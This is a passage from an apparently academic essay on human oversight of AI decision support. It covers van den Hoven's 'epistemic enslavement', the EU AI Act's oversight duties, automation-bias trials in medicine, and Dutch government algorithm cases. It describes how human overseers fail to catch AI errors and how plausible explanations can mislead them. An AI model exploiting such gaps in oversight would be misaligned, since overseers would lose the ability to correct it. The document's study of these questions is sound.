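| General inaccuracy | A program mistakes a dog in a video for a cat | A map showing that the program relied on pixels of grass, or a second program that detects barking |
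| New cases differ from the training data | An employability score takes no account of a new scheme for people with certain skills | A signal that the case is unusual, or the fact that the job seeker qualifies for the scheme |
| Missing features | The score counts school degrees but not coding skills learned since | Further information from the job seeker |
| Bias | A system rejects a woman after recommending an equally qualified man | A test showing that a change of gender would change the result |
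| Spurious correlation | A system predicts criminality from photographs of faces | Scientific evidence that no such link exists |

For spurious correlations they know of no readily available tool, and advise designers to consult the scientific literature before building the system at all.

A defeater must also reach the user in time. On the USS Vincennes, the crew had a log of commercial flights, but the room was dark, the ship's sharp turns threw the documents about, and the time zones confused the operator. Other screens showed the airliner climbing, which did not fit an attack, but they were far from the screen the crew used to follow its path.

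In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided after five minutes that an alert of five American missiles was probably false. He distrusted the warning system, and he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. That second reason came from his knowledge of war, not from the system's designers. This supports Rooksby's case for training, although few users will have such a clear argument.

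Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that defeaters take time to consider, and that users may struggle to combine conflicting evidence and so make some worse decisions. They also accept that users still depend on the whole sociotechnical system, which includes the technology and the people and institutions around it. A barking detector is independent of the program that looks for cats, but the user cannot check the detector either. If both fail on the same videos, she gains very little from having the detector.

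Designers mostly cannot control how much time users have to judge for themselves. Recruiters who use HireVue, a system that scores job interviews, can in principle watch the recordings themselves, but they are under too much time pressure to do so, and only their employer can reduce that pressure.

### Dividing the duties in law

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control" over an autonomous system. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

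The tracing condition can fail even when everyone means well. In one example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that the condition requires.

The European Union's AI Act also divides responsibility between the providers who develop high-risk AI systems and the deployers who use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the version of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must enable the overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

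The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. Employers must tell workers before introducing such a system at the workplace.

These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

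The Act does not refer to van den Hoven, and comparing it with the duties he describes is a matter of interpretation. The providers' duty is close to his duty for designers. The deployers' duty is closer to Rooksby's proposal than to van den Hoven's duty for users, because it falls on the organisation rather than the individual who makes the decision.

The two articles do less to give that person grounds for a decision. An overseer who is allowed to override an output and knows about automation bias can still have no reason to think that the output is wrong. Neither article expressly requires the deployer to give her enough time to check it, although "necessary support" could be read to include time.

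Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. That would give the user something besides the system to rely on, but the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

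## Do people who decide with AI fit the description?

Under the AI Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias, which is a psychological error. The user neglects evidence that the output is wrong, although they have it or could easily get it, so more care or better training might help. Epistemic enslavement, by contrast, is a situation that even a very careful user cannot escape by paying attention.

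The two claims therefore need different evidence. Researchers can show automation bias by giving people wrong advice on cases they would have judged correctly alone. To show enslavement, they would have to describe the workplace: what the user can look at besides the output, how long she has, and whom she can ask. An experiment could also give users strong reasons to be careful. If they then catch the wrong outputs, the problem was bias, but if they still cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, their situation is much closer to that of the controller in the fog.

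### Experiments with wrong advice

Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023) mention automation bias and cite an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In the experiment, 27 radiologists were asked to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

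| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the images in front of them, so they were not narrowly embedded. The most experienced group still graded nearly half of the images correctly after a wrong suggestion, so a skilled radiologist could catch many of the errors by looking.

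In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated and erred far more often (12 times in 40) than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. The figures also compare how the radiologists graded images with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how the radiologists would have graded the 12 images with wrong suggestions without help.

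That missing comparison can matter a lot. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the same pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. Those 93 cases alone would overstate over-reliance, because in 81 of them the pathologist was also wrong without the AI. Only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong to match the AI's error, while 477 changed from wrong to right with AI assistance.

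In the same data, the pathologists working without AI were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but in at least two thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong. Doctors and AI evidently tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so a doctor's own opinion is a weaker check on the AI than her overall accuracy suggests. Doctors would not necessarily catch more of the AI's mistakes by taking more care.

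*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

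The physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice was optional, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. These physicians had more than twelve minutes per case and access to other references, so their conditions were very different from an artificial epistemic niche. Their errors therefore look more like automation bias than enslavement.

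As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that training is useless. It also had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Time pressure is central to van den Hoven's niche, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested its effect. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI, and 38 of those changes replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Those 38 changes made up about 7% of all assessments. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, although estimates made under pressure were further from the truth. The sample was too small for the planned statistical tests, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that time pressure alone does not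 make people defer more often when they can still see the tissue.

People may also rely on a system to alert them when something is wrong. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The moral risk argument is about overruling an output, but in these cases the AI gave no warning that the readers could overrule.

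In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. This supports Rooksby's suspicion that there is nothing special about depending on computers, at least psychologically.

### People who ignore the advice

Other users follow advice much less faithfully. The EU Policy Lab, part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased, and tended to endorse suggestions that matched their own leanings. In an early summary, the EU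 Policy Lab (2024) even wrote that participants "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their own discriminatory preferences, such as considering some nationalities more reliable.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination. The experiment bears on van den Hoven's argument because it shows that a reason can be independent of the system and still be bad. A banker who rejects a recommendation because he distrusts people of the applicant's nationality is not enslaved to the AI, but he still cannot justify his decision.

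Some of the automation bias in experiments may also come from participants who have little reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. The Pakistani trial is a partial exception because its participants were physicians making diagnoses, though no patient was at risk.

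Users also become more likely to defer to AI as its outputs become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education. This deference may be bias, but it may also be sensible, because someone who cannot check a usually reliable system often has good reason to follow it. To tell which it is, we need to know what people at a real workplace could have checked.

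### Immigration officers and the decision tree

Meijer (2011), in *Migration Technology and Public Responsibility*, studied the Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service. Its decision support system contained the formal rules on requests from foreigners, and officially it only advised the officers, who made the decisions. But in an interview at the service in April 2008, Meijer heard that the advice was "often compelling". The program asked officers whether they wanted to use it for a case, and everyone said yes. The officers had never seen the seven-level decision tree behind the advice.

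Meijer describes these officers using van den Hoven's term "epistemic dependence" rather than "epistemic enslavement", and the evidence supports only dependence. The interview does not show that officers had to decide in a hurry or could not ask a colleague. Most of the rules came from official circulars, which an officer could in principle have read, although there were at least 50 a year. But some legal reasoning did not fit into a decision tree, so the developers had to make the law more precise themselves. An officer would not have found the developers' choices in the circulars.

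The officers' own records were not fully independent of the system either. They based their minutes on the file, but the minutes also followed the program's upcoming questions. An officer who doubted the advice and went back to the minutes would therefore have consulted a record already shaped to fit the program. She might have missed a relevant fact because the program had no question about it.

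The system was probably an improvement for some officers. In the early 2000s, the service had to hire several hundred people, many with little expertise, and the system supplied some of the knowledge they lacked. Without it, they would still have needed training before they could exercise independent judgment.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Sattlegger and colleagues go further than Meijer and say that officials in the childcare benefits scandal were epistemically enslaved. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013 to 2019, it used a risk model that scored benefit applications on several dozen indicators, including income and the distance between home and childcare centre. Until October 2018, not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Civil servants manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications, and the authority approved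 the rest automatically.

Sattlegger and colleagues, citing the Venice Commission (the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law), report that reviewers saw only the total score from the model. A reviewer therefore did not know why the model had selected a file. The researchers infer that she had no grounds of her own to suspect the applicant, and that her dependence on the model and her narrow embeddedness amounted to enslavement.

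This is convincing about the suspicion but less so about the decision. The reviewer had to check whether the application was correct, and she had the application itself, so she did not need the model to find out whether a signature was missing. Sattlegger and colleagues think the score probably influenced her judgment, but they do not show that it did, and they say that it is unknown how much discretion she had. The civil servants who complained to their managers could evidently still think for themselves about whether the procedure was right.

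The way the model updated its indicators is a better argument for enslavement. It used the reviewers' verdicts on the files it had selected. If a high score made reviewers more suspicious, their verdicts would have seemed to confirm the score, and the model would have sent them more files of the same kind. Reviewers would then have found it hard to learn from experience that the model was wrong, because their own verdicts would have been part of the evidence for it.

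But even a reviewer who understood the model perfectly could not have prevented most of the harm, which Sattlegger and colleagues attribute mainly to harsh sanctions. Parents had to repay up to five years of benefits in full for errors as small as a missing signature. Anyone who owed more than €3,000 automatically received the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence" and could no longer pay in instalments. The Dutch government concluded that 25,000 to 35,000 people received this label between 2012 and 2019. The label was wrong in 94% of cases.

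That 94% is the error rate of a rule about the size of a debt, not of the algorithm, and it covers a period that begins a year before the model came into use. The model helped determine who faced the rule, and it disproportionately selected people with low incomes or without Dutch nationality. If the authority had picked files at random, the same policy would have ruined other families. Under a milder policy, a wrongly selected family might have suffered only a delay.

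Ministers wanted the benefits service to "operate like a machine". When its civil servants objected, its legal advisers concluded that the service was merely implementing the law. Rules and superiors restricted these officials at least as much as missing knowledge did, but the 1998 definition includes neither rules nor superiors.

### Which niche conditions does current AI meet?

Current AI most clearly meets two of van den Hoven's four conditions, inscrutability and error. Wood and Rebera argue that nobody can trace how a large machine-learning model reaches an output, and that developers may retrain it within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version.

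Errors can also stay hidden for a long time. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how badly it performed because they see one patient at a time. After the study, they knew that there were about seven false alerts for every correct one, which gave them a good reason, independent of the system, not to treat an alert as an order.

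Whether these systems are opaque is less clear than it was in 1998, because a doctor can now ask a language model to explain its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that such explanations can help physicians understand and verify a diagnosis. Sánchez is more sceptical, because an explanation produced after the answer does not reproduce the computation that led to it. A persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) provides some evidence for this worry. In that study, biased answers markedly reduced the benefit physicians got from the models, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

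An explanation can be useful even if it does not describe what happened inside the model. Suppose a model suggests a blood clot in the lung and mentions a swollen leg and an abnormal blood test. The doctor can check both, and if they are as described, they are reasons to suspect a clot, however the model reached its answer. But the model may have responded to something irrelevant and left it out of the explanation, in which case the doctor could confirm every stated fact and be falsely reassured.

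The comparison with a human colleague is limited. If a controller asks a colleague whether he saw the runway himself, the colleague will probably say truthfully where his belief came from, but a language model's answer to such a question has to be checked like its other output.

Ordinary medicine usually doesn't meet the pressure condition, because a clinician can often order another test, call a colleague or see the patient again next week. Pozzi and colleagues add that patients describe their illness in their own ways, which may not fit an AI system's categories, so a clinician who listens may learn something the system cannot process.

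Intensive care is a harder case. A system that predicts circulatory failure is useful because it warns the doctor before the failure happens. She has monitors and can examine the patient, but normal readings now do not refute a prediction about tonight, and if she waits to see whether it comes true, she loses the benefit of the warning. Pozzi and van den Hoven are right that she often cannot assess such an output on the spot. How much this constrains her depends on the treatment. If she can watch the patient more closely or repeat a blood test at little risk, she does not have to choose between obeying the prediction and ignoring it. If the only effective treatment is dangerous and must start immediately, she comes very close to fitting van den Hoven's description.

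### When the AI is better than the doctor

A doctor may have plenty of time and evidence and still be a poor judge of the AI's answer. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* that month. Its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

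If the AI's and the physician's errors are independent, then on the hard cases the AI is right and the physician wrong 0.83 × 0.64 = 53% of the time, and the reverse happens 0.17 × 0.36 = 6% of the time. So when only one of them is right, it is the AI about 90% of the time. For the emergency cases, the figure is about 82%. If physicians and AI tend to fail on the same cases, as in the lung pathology trial, a physician who disagrees with the AI is even less likely to be right.

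These physicians were not in a niche in the 1998 sense, because they could gather their own evidence. Yet one who disagreed with the AI would have had little reason to trust her own conclusion, so greater accuracy strengthens epistemic dependence without making anyone narrowly embedded. A physician who disagreed might not have to decide whose judgment is better, though, since she could often order a test to confirm or exclude the AI's diagnosis. The moral risk argument is much stronger where no such test exists or the result would come too late.

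So far, doctors often do not defer to AI even when they probably should, and in those cases they hardly behave like components of the system. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trade magazine Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. One explanation it offers is algorithm aversion, a tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

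Their independence may not last if it rests on skills that they stop using. Sánchez reports on four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the introduction, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4%. The decline may have another cause, such as a change in the mix of patients, and nobody knows whether it lasts. But during the examination, a doctor relies mainly on her trained eye to check the system. If using the AI weakens that skill, she could become narrowly embedded over the years, even though she has as much time as before and sees the same images.
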